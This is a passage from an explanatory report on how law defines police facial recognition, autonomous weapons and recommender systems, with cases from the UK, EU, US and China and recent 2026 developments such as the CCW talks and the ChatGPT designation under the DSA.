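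If people cannot consent, the question is whether scanning them was necessary. The four correct alerts in the example might justify it if those four people were wanted for murder and the police had no other way to find them. The alerts would be a poor reason if the watchlist contained people with unpaid fines. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled against South Wales Police partly for a reason unrelated to how facial recognition is defined: the rules left officers too much freedom to decide who went on a watchlist and where to put the cameras.

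The ten people whom the system wrongly flagged need some remedy. Illinois lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000, depending on how culpable the company was, which is probably why companies take the state's law so seriously. The Western Australian police commissioner stressed that nobody was arrested over the nine false alerts and nobody complained, though each alert led to an encounter with an officer. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that no harm was done, because someone stopped briefly in the street may not know that a machine made the mistake.

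### Surveillance without a face

Police who are barred from matching faces can often find people another way. The UK Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) separates three groups of tools. Biometric tools recognise a person's face, voice or walk. Inferential tools estimate a person's emotions or actions, as when software alerts the police that someone keeps pacing at a known suicide spot. Object recognition tools identify things, so police might use them to search hundreds of hours of CCTV for a jacket of a certain colour and style.

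The EU's definition of biometric data extends beyond faces to "behavioural characteristics", which would include a person's walk but not a jacket or a number plate. The British definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires that the data allow or confirm unique identification. The AI Act dropped that condition, so it can also regulate systems that infer emotions from a face without identifying the person.

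General-purpose models widen the gap. An analyst could give a chatbot a purchased file of phone locations and ask which phones were near a protest camp overnight and where each phone usually is at night. This would be surveillance without any biometric data. The chatbot could also compare an anonymous post with signed articles to suggest who wrote it, and Illinois expressly excludes "writing samples" from its definition. Such work used to need a team for each target, and some people worry that doing it cheaply for a whole population would shift enough power towards governments to count as transformative. Such surveillance is also an issue in the dispute over military and intelligence uses of Claude, Anthropic's model.

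Face-specific laws don't cover any of this. In 2018, Davey described AI surveillance as the analysis of "video and other data streams", with facial recognition as only one example, but few statutes adopted that broader description. The AI Act covers some of the other uses by listing them. It classifies systems that police use to profile people during investigations as high-risk, and it bans predicting, solely from someone's profile or personality, that they will commit a crime. The Act would not apply to an intelligence service that ran the same analysis only for national security.

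The San Francisco ordinance that banned face recognition also requires approval for any "surveillance technology", which broadly means software or devices used to handle audio, visual, location, biometric or olfactory information that someone could link to a person. A general-purpose model meets this definition when the police use it on location records. Because the definition is so broad, the ordinance has to exempt ordinary office equipment. In 2024, voters let the police try new tools for up to a year before getting approval.

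JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform group, proposes something similar for the UK. Its definition would cover tools that "identify, classify, match, monitor, infer information about, and/or profile" people for a policing purpose. Read literally, this includes a search engine when a detective types a name into it. That is tolerable if the definition only determines which tools face further legal tests, like the EU's definition of an AI system, but not if every covered tool needs a judge's approval.

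### The UK, the US and China in late 2026

Britain is now choosing between these approaches. The police currently rely on common law and various other rules. To understand the rules for the cameras on the high street, a resident of Croydon would need to read four statutes, a national guidance document and local policies. On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law specifically for facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out plans for independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The police could use facial recognition only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. In the example above, a rule like this would raise the share of correct alerts by putting cameras where there are more wanted people. The rule's value depends on how strictly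 courts read "could", since wanted people could be on any busy street.

The government has also widened the scope. It first proposed to cover only law enforcement bodies acting for a law enforcement purpose. Page objected in *Two cameras, two rules* that this left out private cameras filming the same public. The government's reply, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), extends the framework to other public bodies and to "similar technologies", and businesses that use facial recognition against crime will get a separate code. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) adds that the framework will apply in England and Wales and cover some safeguarding work as well as law enforcement.

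The consultation defined a law enforcement purpose by reference to crime and public security, which may not cover administrative immigration enforcement, such as removing someone whose visa has expired. The Home Office already has a policy for using live facial recognition in this kind of enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026).

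As of 17 November, the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, was not yet before Parliament. William Webster, who oversees police biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a given technology was acceptable. London's police aren't waiting for answers and plan to run permanent live facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street from December.

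In the United States the rules are still mostly state and local, and recent disputes have been more about number plates than faces. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) reported in November that at least ten local governments had moved to curb or drop plate readers made by Flock Safety, and the board of Milford, Connecticut, voted to require approval before the city expands surveillance of any kind. Purchased data remains much less restricted. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have banned the sale of precise location data, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). Some of the law on intelligence surveillance is secret, and two senators were demanding that the government declassify a ruling by the court that supervises that surveillance.

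Mainland China has had national rules on facial recognition since June 2025. Organisations may use it only for a specific purpose and when sufficiently necessary, and they can't require a face scan to prove identity if another method would do. Anyone who stores the face data of 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities. The rules exempt research and algorithm training, and they allow cameras in public places where public security requires them, which leaves the police considerable freedom. Hong Kong, which has its own privacy law, is adding facial recognition to its police CCTV network. An inspector must approve each search, and the police may keep the data for up to 180 days.

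## What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so definitions of autonomous weapons come mainly from defence ministries, the Red Cross and disarmament talks at the United Nations. Roughly, an autonomous weapon is one that picks its own targets after a person switches it on. Navies have relied on simple versions for decades, though some people see such weapons as a possible form of transformative AI. Governments disagree even about whether autonomous weapons exist. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects 12 definitions from states and international bodies. France's, from 2016, describes autonomous weapons as "future systems" that "do not currently exist".

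### Four definitions, clause by clause

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the US Department of Defense's policy for developing and using autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once someone has switched them on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because the test is what the weapon can do, one with an autonomous mode qualifies even if its crew rarely uses that mode. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes. The update dropped "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change made little difference.

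The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted similar wording in 2016. Its definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes damaging or neutralising it as well as destroying it. The American directive is less clear, and critics have complained that "select" might not include detecting the target.

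In statements from 2016 and 2018, Britain defined an autonomous system much more narrowly, as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The 2016 version added that the system must understand what a commander wants and why, and must do more than follow rules within fixed limits. Britain later adopted NATO's broader definition but, according to Taddeo and Blanchard, did not withdraw its earlier ones.

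China's 2018 paper lists five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China's proposal seems to require a weapon to have all five characteristics. The fourth, indiscriminate effect, is especially odd in a proposal for new law, because the laws of war already prohibit inherently indiscriminate weapons. China's own army had used a far broader definition in 2011, which covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

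### Three systems under the four definitions

A warship's automatic missile defence has only seconds to work. Its radar detects an approaching object, a computer checks whether the object's speed and course match a missile's, and if they do, the system fires a gun or launches an interceptor. The crew switches the system on and can switch it off.

The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles an area until it finds something to attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari explains how the Harpy works. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any target is. It detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives at a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts the attack.

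The third is software that searches through intelligence and proposes targets. An officer approves or rejects each one, and a separate weapon carries out the strike.

| Definition | Ship's missile defence | Harpy | Target-nominating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Covered, even with a supervising crew | Covered | Not covered, because a person selects the target |
| ICRC, 2016 | Covered | Covered | Not covered, for the same reason |
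| UK, 2016 and 2018 | Not covered, because it follows fixed rules | Not covered, because it matches signals to a list | Not covered, because a person decides |
| China, 2018 | Not covered, because the crew can stop it | Not covered, because it discriminates and does not learn | Not covered, because a person intervenes |

The American and Red Cross definitions describe what a weapon does, whatever technology is inside it. Both cover weapons that armed forces already own. The British and Chinese definitions cover neither of the two weapons discussed here.

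A weapon may yet meet the British definition, although Taddeo and Blanchard thought in 2022 that machines were very unlikely to acquire the understanding it requires. Language models can now turn a goal written in ordinary English into a plan and revise the plan when something goes wrong. Lawyers could dispute whether that is understanding, but they could plausibly argue that a drone controlled by such a model meets the definition. The Chinese definition seems less likely to be met, since few generals would want a weapon that they can't stop and that kills indiscriminately.

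A government that uses a definition like this can support a ban without giving up anything. In 2018, China backed a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, but its definition excluded every weapon with less autonomy. Britain said it had "no plans to develop or acquire such weapons". The campaign group Article 36 replied that this "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on what Britain built. By August 2020, 30 states had endorsed a pre-emptive ban, but that count means little unless they had the same weapons in mind.

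A definition aimed at future weapons is defensible. States may find it easier to give up a weapon before anyone has bought it, and a machine that learns, kills indiscriminately and can't be recalled would be worse than a Harpy. But China's list is wrong to require every feature at once, because a weapon that nobody can stop is dangerous whether or not it learns. Each added condition excludes cases, as in Schuett's sample clause on police facial recognition, and China's five conditions together exclude nearly every weapon.

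### Banning a class or limiting its use

Under a functional definition of autonomous weapons, a total ban would require navies to give up missile defences that protect their crews and, at sea, rarely endanger civilians. People who define the weapons this way therefore tend to argue about how armed forces may use them. The ICRC wants to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and situations of use.

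Norway put similar limits inside its definition, which in 2017 excluded highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within "tightly constrained spatial and temporal limits". This would probably exclude the ship's missile defence, but the Harpy's status is unclear. The ICRC's approach is better because it keeps such weapons covered and makes the limits duties that users can breach. Under Norway's definition, a weapon that stays within the limits is also exempt from every other rule, including any on testing or training.

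The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) have moved the same way. States hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. An expert group of government delegates, the GGE on LAWS, drafted a text for the talks. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025) started from a functional definition and then set out prohibitions and limits. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, states should restrict the targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

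This is the same design as the EU's definition of an AI system, which is broad but paired with duties that apply more narrowly. It also avoids a confusion that Taddeo and Blanchard find in the French definition, which treats autonomy as the absence of human control. For example, a person can decide where and for how long a Harpy flies even though the weapon selects which radar to hit.

How much control that gives depends on what the person can know in advance. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. In the ICRC's view, people must make these judgements before they activate the weapon, and for every strike it might carry out. A person could plausibly do this for a weapon that will spend an hour over open sea, but much less plausibly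 for one that will spend a day over a city, where an enemy radar might stand beside a block of flats and the Harpy's signal library would contain nothing about the flats.

Sari argues that the ICRC's position is impossible to meet in full. Verification applies to the particular object under attack, and when the operator activates the weapon there is no particular object yet. The operator may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the weapon itself has to determine whether the object in front of its sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. If the law reserved every such step to humans, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

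Sari's logic is sound, but it strengthens the case for the ICRC's limits. If a machine must do part of the verification, its users need to confine it to settings where its mistakes are rare and do little harm. Sari himself would let a machine take over a task only when the operator can predict how it will perform and account for its performance afterwards.

Taddeo and Blanchard would make the ability to adapt part of the definition, because a weapon that keeps learning in the field is no longer the one that inspectors tested. This is a good reason for a special rule, but narrowing the definition would exclude the Harpy, which does not learn. The December draft addressed the problem with a rule on use, under which the weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, "including through real-time machine learning".

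### Maven and the school in Minab

All four definitions leave out software that proposes targets to people, although armed forces use a great deal of AI for this. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* describes Israel's use in Gaza of systems called Habsora, Lavender and Where's Daddy, and Ukraine's training of targeting models on battlefield data. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, warns that AI is entering decisions about whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, argues that the spread of modern AI into more military settings is now a more urgent problem than autonomy.

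The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the most important case so far. The American campaign ran at a tempo not seen since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a study covered by UK Defence Journal. The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

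One American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials quoted in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

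The officials and Palantir could both be right. If an old record listed the building as military, the software could have passed it on as designed, and an officer who trusted the screen might not have looked for a newer picture. A planner with paper files could have made the same mistake. Judging how much the AI contributed would require knowing how the school got onto the target list, who approved the strike, how long they spent on it and what warnings they saw. Only the military can answer those questions, so both the claim that AI caused the deaths and Palantir's denial remain unproven.

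The pace gives some reason for concern. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers reviewing targets around the clock could each spend about 14 minutes on a target. The real number of reviewers isn't public, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the pace doesn't prove that anyone rushed. But under the functional definitions, a human selected the target whether an officer studied it for an hour or clicked "approve" after five seconds, so the weapon is not autonomous in either case.

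Drafters could stretch the definition to cover software like Maven. Of the 12 definitions, Switzerland's comes closest. It refers to weapons systems that partly or fully replace a human in tasks governed by the laws of war, "notably in the targeting cycle", but Maven would still have to count as a weapons system. A US Senate bill published by GovInfo has a second category, the "semi-autonomous weapon system", which engages only targets that a human has selected. This category includes weapons that identify possible targets and cue them to operators, but it too covers only weapons. Software that sits in a headquarters and feeds many different weapons does not fit easily into either definition.

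Regulating the approval itself seems more promising than widening the definition of the weapon. The duty to verify targets already applies to any attack, with or without AI. The United States has not ratified the treaty that contains this duty, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual lists checking the accuracy and reliability of information among the precautions an attacker should take. Relying on outdated intelligence is a failure at that step. Governments could require a recent image of each site, a minimum review, and a record of who saw which warnings. The December draft included a measure against automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests, but only for autonomous weapons. It would not cover an officer using Maven, though a developer could set limits in its contracts.

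### The wording of September 2026

In early September the expert group finally agreed on a definition, which it calls a "characterization". Nearly 130 countries accepted it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Paragraph 25 of the group's report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be able to identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator intervening.

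This is a functional definition, close to the American and Red Cross ones. The group had argued over its verbs for two years, dropping "identify" in May 2025 and restoring it in December. Just before the report was adopted, the chair put an interpretation on the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, and that the group had rejected proposals based on purpose.

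He also clarified that, as an exception, a weapon isn't autonomous if it attacks a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the people planning the attack have picked out. If they specify only a category and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, it counts as autonomous. The definition would cover a missile sent to find any tanks in a valley, for example, but not one sent against a single column of tanks that an officer has identified.

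The Harpy is covered on this reading, because its library of radars counts as a category. The ship's missile defence is probably covered too if it can fire on crewed aircraft, even though its purpose is to stop missiles. Software that nominates targets is harder to classify under the final text than under an earlier draft. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that the earlier draft would not cover AI that supports human decisions. That draft required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final text requires only that they operate together.

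Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the change in wording could matter a great deal. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that doesn't need the data to fire. The older wording excluded the station, but the new wording might make it part of the weapon. In a network where any sensor can pass a target to any launcher, nobody could say in advance which components belong to the weapon, and software or sensors might need the legal review that states carry out on new weapons. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

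Sari's reading is possible, but the Minab strike would still fall outside the definition. However loosely the parts are connected, the combination must be able to attack without a human operator's intervention, and in the usual account of Maven an officer approves each strike. The same software would count as part of an autonomous weapon if a commander connected it directly to armed drones.

### The November review conference

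The group's report gave states a text to negotiate from. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), called the report "significantly watered down" but thought it left room for action at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led a push in Geneva for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that figure includes states that are only open to negotiating.

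The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text narrowed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

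The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

A shared definition was evidently not enough to get a treaty. States may have found it easy to agree on partly because it imposed no duties. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that paragraph 25 was merely descriptive, and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Once prohibitions depend on the paragraph, states with weapons like the Harpy will have a reason to reopen it. Countries that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as other countries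 did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They could then adopt a stricter text, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless those countries joined.

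## What counts as a recommender system?

A recommender system chooses what each user of a website or app sees, such as the next video on TikTok or the products on Amazon's front page. The EU's definition, in its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, includes many systems that don't use AI. California and China use quite different definitions.

### How a feed ranks posts

A large platform can't afford to score every post for every user, so it works in stages. The first, candidate selection, uses cheap methods to shrink the pool, for example by taking recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar people liked. When Twitter (now X) published much of its code in 2023, this stage picked about 1,500 posts out of hundreds of millions. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies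 each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top. With only likes and replies, the score is:

s = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply)

Suppose one candidate is a friend's holiday photo and the other is a stranger's angry post about parking. A like has a weight of 1.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply has a weight of 2 | Score if a reply has a weight of 10 |
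|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Parking post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The parking post ranks above the photo once a reply counts for more than five likes, although the model's predictions about the user haven't changed. People at the company choose these weights. In Twitter's 2023 code, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

### The EU definition doesn't need AI

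The DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines a recommender system as a "fully or partially automated system used by an online platform" to suggest or prioritise information, including by "determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". The definition doesn't require a model or learning from data, so a hobby forum that automatically puts the newest post first has a recommender system.

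The AI Act would probably not cover the forum's sorting rule, because the Commission excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The DSA's approach is better for this purpose, because a platform can't escape it by swapping a neural network for an older method, and it places little burden on harmless services. The basic duty is to explain in the terms of service what mainly determines the order. The forum could do that in a sentence, and small companies are exempt.

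The words "online platform" narrow the definition much more. A platform stores and publishes information for its users, so a shop that sells only its own goods could run the same recommendation software as Amazon and fall outside the definition. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, accepted a similar difference in treatment, reasoning that a marketplace carries listings from a great many sellers and doesn't necessarily know what is in all of them.

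### Forty-five million users

The DSA's heavier duties apply only to services that also average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. This threshold measures reach and, like a threshold for training compute, lets officials check a number instead of assessing the danger directly.

Once the Commission designates a service as "very large", the provider must assess the systemic risks that the service's design creates, including risks to minors, mental health and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit, let researchers see some of its data, and offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. For example, a list of the most popular posts in the country would meet the profiling requirement.

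Profiling can remain the default, so the option without profiling helps only people who find and choose it. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, says platforms should present the options equally and not nudge users towards profiling.

Amazon asked the General Court to annul its designation, arguing that marketplaces don't cause systemic risks and that the EU could have used qualitative criteria instead of a user count. The court rejected both arguments in November 2025. Amazon didn't dispute that judging services case by case would have taken longer and cost the Commission more. The court agreed that having to offer a no-profiling option restricts Amazon's freedom of expression, but found that consumer protection justified it, partly because Amazon can still profile users who don't opt out.

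The threshold is a sensible way to allocate a regulator's time, but it is a poor measure of the danger to any one child, who is no safer on an app with 44 million users than on one with 46 million. Roblox, a gaming platform, only just qualified in August 2026 with 46.6 million users, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the total of designated services at 28.

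TikTok is the main test of what these duties require. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the app's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, broke the DSA. It added findings on the protection of minors in July. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the Commission turned to the recommender itself on 6 November. The Commission objects that watching videos about sadness or body image leads the "For You" feed to recommend more of them, and that TikTok neither properly assessed this risk nor did enough to reduce it.

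Officials told reporters that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. The findings aren't final, and TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance met its reported revenue target for 2025.

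### "Addictive feeds" in the United States

American state laws on recommender systems mostly concern children. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's verifiable consent before showing a minor a feed that draws on the minor's viewing history or on other information associated with the minor or the minor's device. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and requires companies to assess by 2027 whether each user is a minor. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

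Under EU law, software can count as a recommender system if it puts information in order, while California's definition of an addictive feed depends on whose data the software uses and how old that person is. A newest-first feed of accounts that a teenager follows is therefore a recommender system in the EU but not an addictive feed in California. California's definition also excludes a feed that shows every child the most-watched videos in the country, since it uses nobody's personal data. At a hearing in June, the state gave the example of a girl who passed out after her feed showed her a video of the "blackout challenge", but a feed ranked by popularity could show the same video.

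Other states use different triggers. Florida's law applies to platforms that use personal data to select content, have features such as infinite scroll, and are used for two hours or more a day by at least a tenth of their daily users under 16. An Arkansas law prohibits algorithms that could "cause" a user to commit suicide, buy drugs or develop an eating disorder, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). The Arkansas law targets harm directly, but an engineer can't tell from a ranking formula whether the algorithm could cause it. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, is challenging the law.

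The companies argue that choosing what to show people is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely refused to block SB 976 (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, opinion by Nelson, 2025). It did block a provision that let parents hide the number of likes on posts, because it singled out particular content (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*). The court also held that a challenge to how the law applies to a particular company's feed requires that company to take part, so Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases that November.

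On 5 August 2026 District Judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976's feed provisions. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had treated content moderation as protected expression, but the majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. Davila treated the feeds covered by SB 976 as feeds of that kind. He reasoned that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, but is predicting what someone will watch when it shows them cat videos.

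Davila's comparison to a mirror fits the prediction stage well but fits the weights less well. According to internal documents reported by the *Washington Post*, Facebook started counting emoji reactions, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017 and had cut the angry face's weight to zero by 2020. A company that lowers a weight because it thinks anger spoils discussion is plausibly expressing a view, but it needn't be expressing one when it raises a weight to keep people scrolling. One formula can contain both kinds of choice. The comparison also assumes that engagement reveals what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that Twitter users did not prefer the political posts that its algorithm picked for them.

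Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey objects on different grounds in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026), arguing that the law infringes teenagers' own right to find and receive speech. That argument would not depend on whether the platform's ranking is expressive. The Ninth Circuit has not yet decided the appeal, and Davila has refused to suspend the provisions in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law during appeal* (2026).

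In June, the Sixth Circuit also ruled for Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media, and in October the Eleventh Circuit found Florida's restrictions likely constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026).

### China's five kinds of algorithm

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, cover services that use five kinds of algorithms to provide information to users: generation and synthesis, personalised pushing, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and scheduling and decision-making. The last kind includes the software that assigns orders to food couriers, which few people outside China would call a recommender. The rules also require delivery platforms to improve how they set couriers' pay and working hours.

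Like the DSA, the provisions let users opt out of personalisation, but they go further by also letting users delete the labels a service has attached to them. They also forbid models that lead users of any age into addiction. Their second trigger is the ability to shape public opinion or mobilise society, and a service with that ability must register its algorithm with the authorities, however many users it has. The rules also require services to promote "mainstream" values, so the government uses the same definition to protect users and to control what they read.

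### What changing a feed does to people

The largest experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to either the usual ranking or a newest-first feed for three months. The newest-first feed reduced time spent by about a fifth on Facebook and a tenth on Instagram. People who had it saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more material from untrustworthy sources on both services. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change.

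Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had adjusted its algorithm around the election to suppress misinformation, so the comparison group wasn't seeing the normal feed. This weakens the result on untrustworthy sources more than the result on time spent.

A newer experiment on X suggests another reason why attitudes didn't change. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise the issues Republicans emphasised. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, apparently because the algorithm had already led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the newest-first feed.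 If feeds generally work like this, switching the algorithm off for long-standing users, as the 2020 experiment did, would tend to understate its influence.

A regulator could also leave the ranking in place and change what it favours. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on X without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension moved posts hostile to the other party or to democracy up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect was small but quick, and California's law doesn't mention the kind of content that caused it.

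These experiments support the claim that personalised ranking keeps people on an app for longer. They provide little evidence about teenagers' mental health, because they studied adults and mostly measured political outcomes. Two Amnesty International studies of TikTok, which Dittmer (2026) describes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, are more relevant. They documented how the feed can draw children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. But they relied largely on test accounts posing as 13-year-olds, which can show what the feed delivers but not how it affects viewers. California is acting on a plausible risk before there is good experimental evidence of how large it is.

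### When the recommender is a chatbot

Someone might ask a chatbot which running shoes to buy, what happened in the news today, or whom to vote for. Each answer does much of what a feed does and shows fewer alternatives.

| Law | A newest-first feed | A chatbot's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Covered | Probably covered when the chatbot searches the web; otherwise unclear |
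| California, SB 976 | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| China, 2022 provisions | Probably covered, as ranking | Covered, as generation |

The EU definition covers the act of suggesting, but it may not cover the company behind a chatbot, because a chatbot is not clearly an "online platform". On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online *search engine*, based on the 159.1 million monthly users of its search function. The duty to offer a no-profiling option applies to search engines "that use recommender systems" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Those words would be pointless if only platforms could have a recommender system, so a court would probably apply them. OpenAI might then have to offer shoe recommendations that ignore what ChatGPT remembers about the customer.

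It is less clear whether ChatGPT counts as a search engine when it answers without searching. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that it does, because it meets the same need using information absorbed in training. But the DSA refers to searches of "in principle, all websites", and a model answering from memory searches none. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests an easier way to cover these answers. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", which could include the rest of the chatbot.

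The category also depends on where a company puts its chatbot. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is on X (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

Advice on voting matters under the DSA whether or not it counts as a recommendation, because harm to elections is among the risks that OpenAI must assess from January 2027. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the national election of October 2025 and found that they put one of the same two parties first more than half the time, largely regardless of the test voters' stated views. Harm to media pluralism is another listed risk, so OpenAI should also examine which news sites ChatGPT cites.

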